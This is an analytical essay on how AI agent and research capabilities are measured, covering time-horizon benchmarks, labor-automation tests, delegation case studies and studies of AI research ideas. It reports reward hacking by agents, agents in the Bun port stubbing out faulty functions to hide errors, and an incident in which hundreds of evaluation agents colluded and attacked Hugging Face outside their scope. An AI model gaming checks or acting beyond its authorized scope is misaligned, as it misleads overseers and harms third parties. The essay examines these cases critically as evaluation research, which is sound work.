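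Mythos Preview was the last model METR had added to this series when Metavert read the file. On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons on different task suites measure somewhat different things, so a new figure shouldn't go at the end of the old series without a note.

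Opus 4.5 shows how much a change of task suite can alter the estimates for the same model. Its 50% horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320 with the new tasks, then fell to about 294 after the correction, while its 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes to 49. The slope in the formula steepened from 0.41 to 0.54, and the predicted success rate on a 24-hour task fell from 28% to 23%.

The harness can have a similar effect. When METR moved to new testing software and reran the original tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Most of these shifts could be due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software.

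Changing the test tasks affects the measured growth rate much less than it affects the estimates for some models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR got the same figure for the whole period, but doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. On the original suite, these were 165 and 109 days. The switch from the original suite lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

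A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress in ability. The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It holds fairly well over most of the range, but between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5's original 80% horizon of 27 minutes also falls within it. Because difficulty barely changes with length there, a small change in success rate can move the horizon a long way, which is a reason not to read much into the exact number.

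### What a horizon can show about the agent stage

Suppose "several days" means at least three working days, or 24 hours of human work. Time Horizon 1.1 can't establish that a system can finish tasks that long. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

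More runs wouldn't remove this uncertainty. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models now complete some of the hardest tasks in the suite. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At the low end, the model would fail more often than not on a day's work, and at the high end it would usually complete a week's. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein on this estimate: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

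The suite is much better at ruling systems out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval ended below two hours, so nobody could reasonably claim that it did several days of software work at even a 50% success rate. The longer tasks in the November update should help measure the strongest current models, but timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive. METR already estimated how long people would need for most of its eight-hour tasks, and results will probably depend more on such estimates as tasks get longer.

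### How to count cheating

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches its runs for signs of reward hacking, automatically and by hand. Several people review the suspicious runs before deciding whether to change the score.

That decision can matter more than anything else in the calculation. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours under the strictest treatment of cheating, 71 hours under a more lenient one, and over 270 hours under the most lenient. The slope explains why the range is so wide. If Sol's curve were as shallow as Opus 4.5's, raising its success rate on 11.3-hour tasks from 50% to about 75% would be enough to move the horizon from 11.3 hours to 71, and raising it to about 86% would move the horizon to 270. Scoring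 roughly a third of the attempts differently can therefore change the estimate from a day and a half of work to almost seven weeks.

Counting cheating as failure is right for measuring whether the agent did the job, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly if cheating hadn't been easier. Dropping attempts that involved cheating avoids penalizing the model, but it biases the result if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't do. Counting those attempts as successes gives a rough upper limit, but is hard to defend for any claim about useful work. For the agent stage, counting cheating as failure seems best, since a customer who receives a faked result still has to get the work done.

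### Testing computer use with OSWorld 2.0

METR's tasks mostly involve code, but many office jobs involve moving information between programs by clicking, typing and dragging, which requires different abilities. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can identify the right button and still fail because it clicks slightly to one side.

OSWorld 2.0 tests this kind of work with 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents need more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. Most tasks require information from at least two applications or services, and the test includes 31 self-hosted websites. It is harder and more realistic than the first version, but a typical task still takes a person only a fraction of a working day, so even a perfect score wouldn't show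 that an agent could work for several days.

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. Full-completion scoring, or "binary accuracy", gives credit only when the agent completes the whole task. Partial-credit scoring also gives credit for the parts it got right. Suppose every task has ten equally weighted parts. An agent that got eight parts right on every task would score 80% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. An agent that completed half the tasks and got no parts right on the rest would score 50% on both. The two scores rank these agents in opposite orders, so no formula can convert one score into the other. Longer tasks widen the gap between the scores. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of getting each of ten parts right, it would average 95% with partial credit but complete only about 60% of its tasks.

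Partial credit is better for tracking progress while agents still fail most tasks, and it matters to users who can easily find and fix what is missing. Full completion is closer to what "finish alone" means. A developer that quotes a partial-credit score next to a rival's full-completion score is comparing two different quantities.

Differences between harnesses can also make scores hard to compare. The main official results generally come from agents that use only the graphical interface, whereas the system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can also type commands to the operating system, which is often a quicker way to find or change files. The paper reports both kinds of accuracy. Some tasks also need information or permission from the user, and in these tests another AI model plays the user. Judging OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is "the world's best computer use model" therefore requires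 knowing which score, tools and simulated user the comparison used.

### Whether software tasks stand for other work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. Much of the argument rests on differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real ones. A computer must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with others, few require the agent to use a limited resource carefully, and few carry severe penalties for mistakes. Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample.

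*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), gives some idea of how much the complaint about the sample matters. If METR's human times were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and accounting for those attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the trend. METR says the people it hires don't know the project as an employee would, so its human times are probably too long and its horizons overstated.

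The difference between software and other work is a more serious problem than the sample. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the group's method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 12-hour horizon in software could have one of a few minutes in some other job. METR thus defends the growth trend but concedes most of Witkin's point about the level of the horizons. Witkin still goes too far, because researchers can use the same tasks and human times to compare one model with the next. But a software horizon can't support a claim that a system is an agent in general.

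METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The November update tested judgment more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and math, so a suite of such tasks probably favors the models' strongest abilities.

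Data from real workplaces suggest the same thing. Naam estimates that the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

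## Checking whether people can hand real work to agents

A benchmark task usually comes with a clear goal, all the necessary files and a rule for scoring the result. Office work often has none of these. A manager who asks for "a plan for the spring launch" may not have decided what the launch is for, the budget may be in a colleague's inbox, and the job isn't over until the manager accepts the plan. An agent with a high test score may therefore save its user very little time if the user has to spend an afternoon writing the brief and the next morning checking the result.

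### Two tests built on professional work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, mostly past jobs bought from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, audio editing, game development and data analysis. An agent gets the original brief and files and has to return the finished work. Three people compare it with what the professional delivered and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

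When the Remote Labor Index (RLI) came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The few projects it completed were cheap, together worth 1.2% of the total value. Many failures were basic, with 36% of the agents' deliverables incomplete and 18% containing corrupted files. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the brief called for eight minutes. Agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

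The latest results are much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the update to July 2026 and gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The center also used a stronger harness than before, so the rise isn't due to the models alone. Even the best agent tested still fails about five projects in six, though these results predate GPT-6 Astra.

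OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller pieces of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, each with a request and a finished deliverable. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the human and AI versions without being told which was which, although some models had recognizable styles. The experts rated work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. That model is more than a year old, and its successors very probably do better.

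| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent delivers | A whole freelance project | One piece of work, such as a report or slide deck |
| Size | 240 projects in 23 categories | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, 220 of them public |
| Time a person needs | Mean 28.9 hours, median 11.5 | Mean 7 hours |
| What the judges decide | Whether a client would accept it in place of the professional's work | Which of the unlabeled versions is better |
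| Best score in the 2025 paper | 2.5% | 47.6% |

The two 2025 scores are from models of about the same generation, so progress in AI doesn't explain the nineteenfold gap. The kind of work explains part of it. RLI leans toward design, video and 3D modeling, where an agent has to look at or listen to its own output to find mistakes, and Mazeika and colleagues found that agents were poor at this. GDPval has more of the writing and office work that language models do well. RLI's projects are also longer, and one missing part can make a whole project unacceptable.

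The method of judging also affects the scores. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a deliverable slightly worse than the professional's will still win fairly often, whereas in RLI it should fail nearly every time. Winning a GDPval comparison also doesn't mean the work is ready to use, because the better of two drafts may still need an hour of corrections.

RLI's judges agreed 94% of the time, but this is limited evidence of their accuracy, because judges who rejected everything would have agreed 100% of the time and been right about almost all of the 2025 deliverables. RLI's judges also spent an average of 11 minutes on each deliverable, which is enough to notice that a video lasts only eight seconds but perhaps not a wrong dimension in an engineering drawing. The automation rate may therefore become too high as the obvious faults disappear.

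Neither test covers conversation between the person requesting the work and the one doing it. GDPval's requests contain all the context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that removing some of it made models do worse. RLI leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that AI should become more useful in practice as scores on such tests improve, but that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

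More recent models still fail often when the outcome is easy to verify. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks based on professional workflows, the best system passes 45.9% and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. OpenAI's description of Astra as state of the art at professional work may well be true, but it is a comparison with other models, not a measure of how often a client could use Astra's work.

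### How much people still supervise

The best field evidence comes from programming, because companies already give agents a great deal of that work. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to a shared program, normally for a colleague to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label.

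He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI, after comparing each developer with their own past and with colleagues in the same month. Some of their other methods give smaller and less certain effects. They regard the results as an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases. In code from before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance.

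Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Because the total had also grown, about nine times as many pull requests as before went through without human review. When people did review the code, they more often approved it without comment. Similarly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person and an AI together were closed without explicit review.

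The code doesn't seem to have become much worse. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they didn't fix AI-written code unusually often in the two weeks after merging it. But these measures miss many defects, and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause problems. The drop in review shows how much checking the company gave up under pressure to meet a target, but it is much weaker evidence of how much checking the agents' work needed.

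A large increase in code can come with a much smaller increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. App stores had more new apps, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

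Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. For a single stage, and assuming for illustration that both inputs have equal weight, the output is

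$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *X* is the incoming code and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. If agents raise *X* to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 24%. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. On this account, people would get far more out of agents if the agents could also take over reviewing and releasing, which would require trusting them to do it. The evidence doesn't rule out a simpler explanation for the app stores, which is that many of the new apps aren't very good or that users haven't found them yet.

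### The Bun port

In the most impressive case of delegation so far, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to rewrite Bun, the widely used program he created for running JavaScript code outside a browser. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust to prevent a common class of memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used about 50 agent workflows, which ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

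Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full translation took about two days, but none of it compiled. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the outputs and changed the workflows when something went wrong. Early on, agents interfered with one another's unsaved work. Later, some made errors disappear by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, until he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

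Measured by elapsed time or human effort, this was far more than "several days" of work. But Sumner kept giving feedback while the agents led, so it reached at most Level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user acts as a consultant. Much of the work also came in small pieces, such as translating one of 1,448 files or fixing one of about 16,000 compiler errors, unlike a single task that is hard to keep track of over weeks.

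The conditions were also unusually good. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and an existing test suite with over a million checks could verify that it did. Most managers have no such specification or tests for a marketing plan. Even so, Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one, the agents left in a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

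Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral source. However, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked one of Sumner's claims, that Anthropic's coding product was already running on the new version, and found signs of this on his own computer.

### Dependability is a separate condition

A person who hands over a task also cares about what the agent does along the way. If it books the right flight but reads the user's private messages to find the dates, it has completed the task, but the user still shouldn't leave it unsupervised. Morris and colleagues therefore expect a fully autonomous system to consult people when appropriate and to act in line with what they want without constant oversight.

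AutomationBench-AA is one of the few benchmarks that measure this. It has 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Its main score is the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any of the rules it was given. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 48.6%. This score is better than one that ignores violations, but a model that is a nuisance because it often gives up could score the same as one that is dangerous because it often breaks rules to finish.

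An incident in July 2026 shows that agents can be capable without being dependable. During one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found in an August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

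The agents kept going for days, divided up the work and overcame real obstacles without anyone's help, which is more sustained independent action than most benchmarks require. But the delegation failed completely, because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face and the people responsible for them didn't stop them in time. The incident shows that hundreds of copies of an agent can go wrong together. These agents were taking a hacking test, so we can't tell from the incident how often agents would do something similar during ordinary office work.

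Two months later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. So OpenAI treated staying within scope as a condition for release, separate from the model's capabilities.

### Whether the agent stage has been reached

The argument that the agent stage has been reached relies on OpenAI's wording, which doesn't include a success rate or rule out supervision. Agents have worked for days on a user's behalf, and Anthropic now ships a product that depends on the result. Junior employees also need supervision and make mistakes, but people still delegate real work to them.

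The case against relies on the words "on a user's behalf". An agent that acts for days in ways its user would forbid isn't acting on the user's behalf, however capable it is. An agent that fails five out of six freelance projects also isn't a general substitute for a freelancer. The comparison with junior employees is weaker than it looks too, because an employer can usually learn what a junior employee will and won't do after a few months of work, while a new model may behave differently from the last one.

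The second reading is more convincing for an unqualified claim. The first is fair for the narrower claim that agents can carry out days of software work when a good automatic test exists and an expert supervises. A developer who means the narrower claim should state both conditions, because a buyer outside software is likely to lack them.

### What would justify leaving a system alone for several days

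The test would have to use assignments that people actually need done, written in their own words and with the usual gaps. The assignments should cover many kinds of work, and each should take a person at least three working days. Nobody would steer the agent once it had started, though it could ask questions. Some assignments should leave out a necessary fact or include two conflicting instructions, so that testers can see whether the agent asks when it should and otherwise keeps working.

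The clients should use the work for a few weeks before deciding whether to accept it, rather than deciding after 11 minutes. They should also record how long they spent on writing the brief, dealing with questions, and checking and repairing the work. If this adds up to two days on a three-day job, the agent has saved only one day.

An outside auditor would need the complete record of what each agent did, and should report forbidden actions separately from failed tasks. Showing that such actions are rare takes many runs. If testers see none in *n* independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be almost 1%, so a company with 1,000 such assignments a year could still expect up to ten violations. Lowering this limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs.

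The runs also have to be independent. Agents that share a model may all fail for the same reason, especially if they can exchange messages, so 700 copies working together are closer to one test than to 700. The number of runs needed also depends on what an agent could damage. A company can tolerate a higher failure rate, and so needs fewer runs, if it gives the agent only a copy of the relevant files and no way to spend money or contact outsiders, provided someone has tested whether the agent can get around those limits.

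## Testing research ideas under controlled conditions

The innovator stage requires ideas that are new to human knowledge, which is hard to check because no judge has read everything. An expert may think a proposal is original when it was published years earlier, and even an original proposal may not work. Researchers have therefore tested separately whether AI-generated ideas seem new, whether they are new, and whether they are good.

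### What counts as new

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1936–2025) distinguished two ways an idea can be new. It is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person or system that has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before. A child who notices that adding up the odd numbers in order always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has had a P-creative idea, but the ancient Greeks had it first. The innovator stage requires H-creativity, but P-creativity is still useful evidence, because a system that can reach old ideas without having seen them can probably reach some new ones the same way.

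Boden also described three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity is joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when linguists borrow methods from genetics to work out how languages are related. Exploratory creativity is finding something nobody had noticed within a field's accepted rules, such as a new molecule in a known family. Transformational creativity is changing the rules so that people can think things that made no sense before, as when mathematicians made non-Euclidean geometry possible by giving up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

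OpenAI's wording of Level 4 does not require transformation, meaning a change to the rules of a field. Most published research combines existing ideas or explores within existing rules, so a system could reach the innovator stage by doing only that. A developer who compares a system with Einstein is making a much stronger claim.

For Boden, a creative idea also has to be valuable, because novelty is easy to achieve. A plan to test whether language models do arithmetic better when the question is in Latin and spelled backwards is probably new, but almost certainly worthless.

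### Comparing proposals without knowing who wrote them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, each wrote one project proposal. They had ten days and received $300, plus $1,000 if reviewers ranked their idea among the best five. Seventy-nine researchers, including some of the writers, then reviewed the human and AI proposals without knowing which were which. Nobody reviewed their own proposal.

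The AI proposals came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each topic, the system looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. Removing near-duplicates left only about 200 ideas per topic, so asking for more ideas soon produced mostly repeats.

Si and colleagues matched human and AI proposals by topic so that differences between topics would not affect the reviewers' scores. Each human writer chose one of seven topics, including coding, bias and mathematics, and the AI wrote a proposal on the same topic. All the proposals used the same template, which covered the problem, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them all in one style, and the lead researcher checked that the human ideas had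 kept their content. In a small trial, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10. The last column covers AI ideas the lead researcher picked by hand to estimate how good the system's best ideas were.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, picked by a person |
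|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty held up in all three of the study's statistical tests. Its slightly lower feasibility could be due to chance.

However, the AI beat fairly ordinary human ideas written to a deadline, not the specialists' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas.

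The reviewers also often disagreed. When half of them sorted ideas into the best and worst quarters, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 72% for similar papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference. The reviewers' overall scores closely followed their scores for excitement and novelty but were almost unrelated to feasibility, so a proposal could score well by sounding original. Although many reviewers cited earlier papers, a high novelty score shows only that the idea was new to them, while H-creativity requires an idea to be new in human history.

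### Carrying out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ideas from the first study worked. It randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who didn't know whether their idea came from an AI or a person. Each researcher spent an average of about 100 hours writing the code, running the experiments and reporting the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

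| Average score | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas went from first place to second on every measure. The study's firmest result is that their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. It doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. If each idea counts once, the remaining differences between human and AI ideas could be due to chance. Some become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

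The fall seems to happen mainly because people reviewing a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One AI-generated idea was an elaborate method for getting a model to respond with empathy, and a reviewer of the finished project noted that it did little better than a basic empathy prompt.

Two other explanations account for at most part of the drop. The researchers replaced planned evaluations by people with automatic ones in six of the projects testing AI ideas and in none of those testing human ideas, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. The AI ideas in this study also started with unusually high scores for expected effectiveness, about half a point above the AI average in the first study. Some of that half point was probably luck that wouldn't last into a second round of reviews, but their effectiveness score fell by 1.9 points.

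Both studies used a model that is now more than two years old, and both covered only new ways of prompting language models, a field in which projects are quick and cheap. Their methods are useful for designing similar tests, but their results are a poor measure of what AI can do now. No execution study of similar size seems to have tested a newer model.

### A newer comparison

In the most recent blind review, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote proposals in four areas of computing, using only literature published through 2025. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 of these proposals alongside 96 research papers from 2026. The AI proposals scored lower than the papers on every measure, including contribution (45 out of 100, against 54), expected success (50 against 71) and overall rating (39 against 49).

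The human ideas in this comparison were much stronger than those in the 2024 study, so the result doesn't show that AI has become worse at producing ideas. Researchers had chosen to pursue and publish these ideas, presumably after dropping others that failed, whereas the 2024 writers mostly came up with theirs on the spot. Most of the models were also small or built for speed, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none was among the strongest available. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on soundness and contribution but lower on expected success, and the review included only 16 of its proposals.

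The blinding was weak too. Reviewers labeled the AI proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time, so prejudice against AI could have lowered the scores. They also gave that label to human papers 39% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how well more than 90,000 proposals anticipated the ideas in the 2026 papers. The AI proposals covered those ideas only 18% as well as the human papers covered one another's. The proposals matched the human researchers' problems far more often than their solutions.

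A low match with human ideas could mean that an AI's ideas are weak or that they are original, since a truly original idea wouldn't match anything. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but got the worst reviews. Zhong and colleagues reply that reviewers gave the lowest chance of success to AI proposals with no human counterpart, which suggests that most of those ideas were weak rather than ahead of their time. This is reasonable as a claim about the average proposal, but it relies on reviewers' predictions of success, which the 2025 study found can be badly wrong.

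### Looking for copied ideas

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked reviewers to assume that proposals were copied, which none of the experiments above did. They gave 13 experts a total of 50 machine-written research documents and told them to look for the sources. Thirty-six were proposals newly generated with Si and colleagues' software, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were complete papers by another AI system.

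The experts scored similarity from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and emailed the earlier papers' authors to check. These authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% including cases where the authors couldn't be reached. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

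One of Si and colleagues' published examples proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper had used the same technique but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the 2024 experiment had missed the overlap.

The study has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI copies more than people do. Experts who look for copying may see too much of it. In four cases, the earlier authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more. Those authors may themselves be quick to agree that someone has borrowed their work. Still, anyone can check the cases by comparing the documents, and even 12 confirmed cases are enough to show that a good novelty score from reviewers can't establish H-creativity.

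Whether the model copied the method or reinvented it makes little difference to a claim that the model is an innovator, because neither adds to human knowledge. Reinvention would still be interesting because it would be P-creative, meaning that the idea was new to the model.

### Why automatic checks miss copying

Si and colleagues' software included a novelty check, which searched an academic database and used a language model to judge whether any of the papers found were too similar. The check rejected only about 1% of proposals. To see why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals, then tested several ways of detecting them.

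| Method | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| Language model given both the proposal and its source | 89% |
| Language model that has to search for the source | 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 69% (GPT-4o) |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system (36 proposals) | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker (36 proposals) | 0% |

The models could usually recognize a copy when given the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. A search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to turn up a paper about a "weighted adjacency matrix", and a program that looks for matching text will find none if every sentence is new. All the test proposals were copies, so these figures don't show how often the checks would wrongly flag an original proposal as a copy.

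Newer studies suggest that language models are still poor judges of novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that models consistently rated machine-written research questions as highly novel, contradicting human experts. The models often overlooked that a question was narrow or closely tied to its source. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that experts had already judged, and found that they tended to avoid rating ideas as either completely unoriginal or highly novel. Their written reasons still resembled the experts', so a convincing explanation is not a sign that the score is right. A developer's claim of novelty is therefore very weakly supported if the only evidence is another model's approval.

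### Training a model only on the past

A different approach is to test whether a model can make a famous discovery that is missing from its training data. People often credit this test to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI". In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar test, in which an AI system has to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs independently.

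The test uses an idea that a century of physics has shown to be important, and the model can't copy it because it isn't in the training text. The test also targets transformational creativity, where skeptics expect AI to fail. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that AI is good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction but has no mechanism for inventing a hypothesis to explain the facts. Zahavy uses general relativity as the example because Einstein had so few observations to work from. A model that passed the test would refute this argument.

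The difficulty of this test depends heavily on the training cutoff. By the end of 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity, argued that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and predicted that the sun bends starlight. A model trained on texts up to 1911 could therefore have read roughly half of the work that led him to general relativity. A 1904 cutoff would make the test much harder because it would exclude all of this work.

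### The models so far

Several groups have trained models on old text. These models include TimeCapsuleLLM and Ranke-4B, from 2025, and GPT-1900, Talkie and TypewriterLM, from 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM and compared it with other models in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They tested whether the models could recall historical events from before their cutoff dates and answer difficult grade-school science questions. The science questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

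| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Past events recalled | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 6% | 24% |
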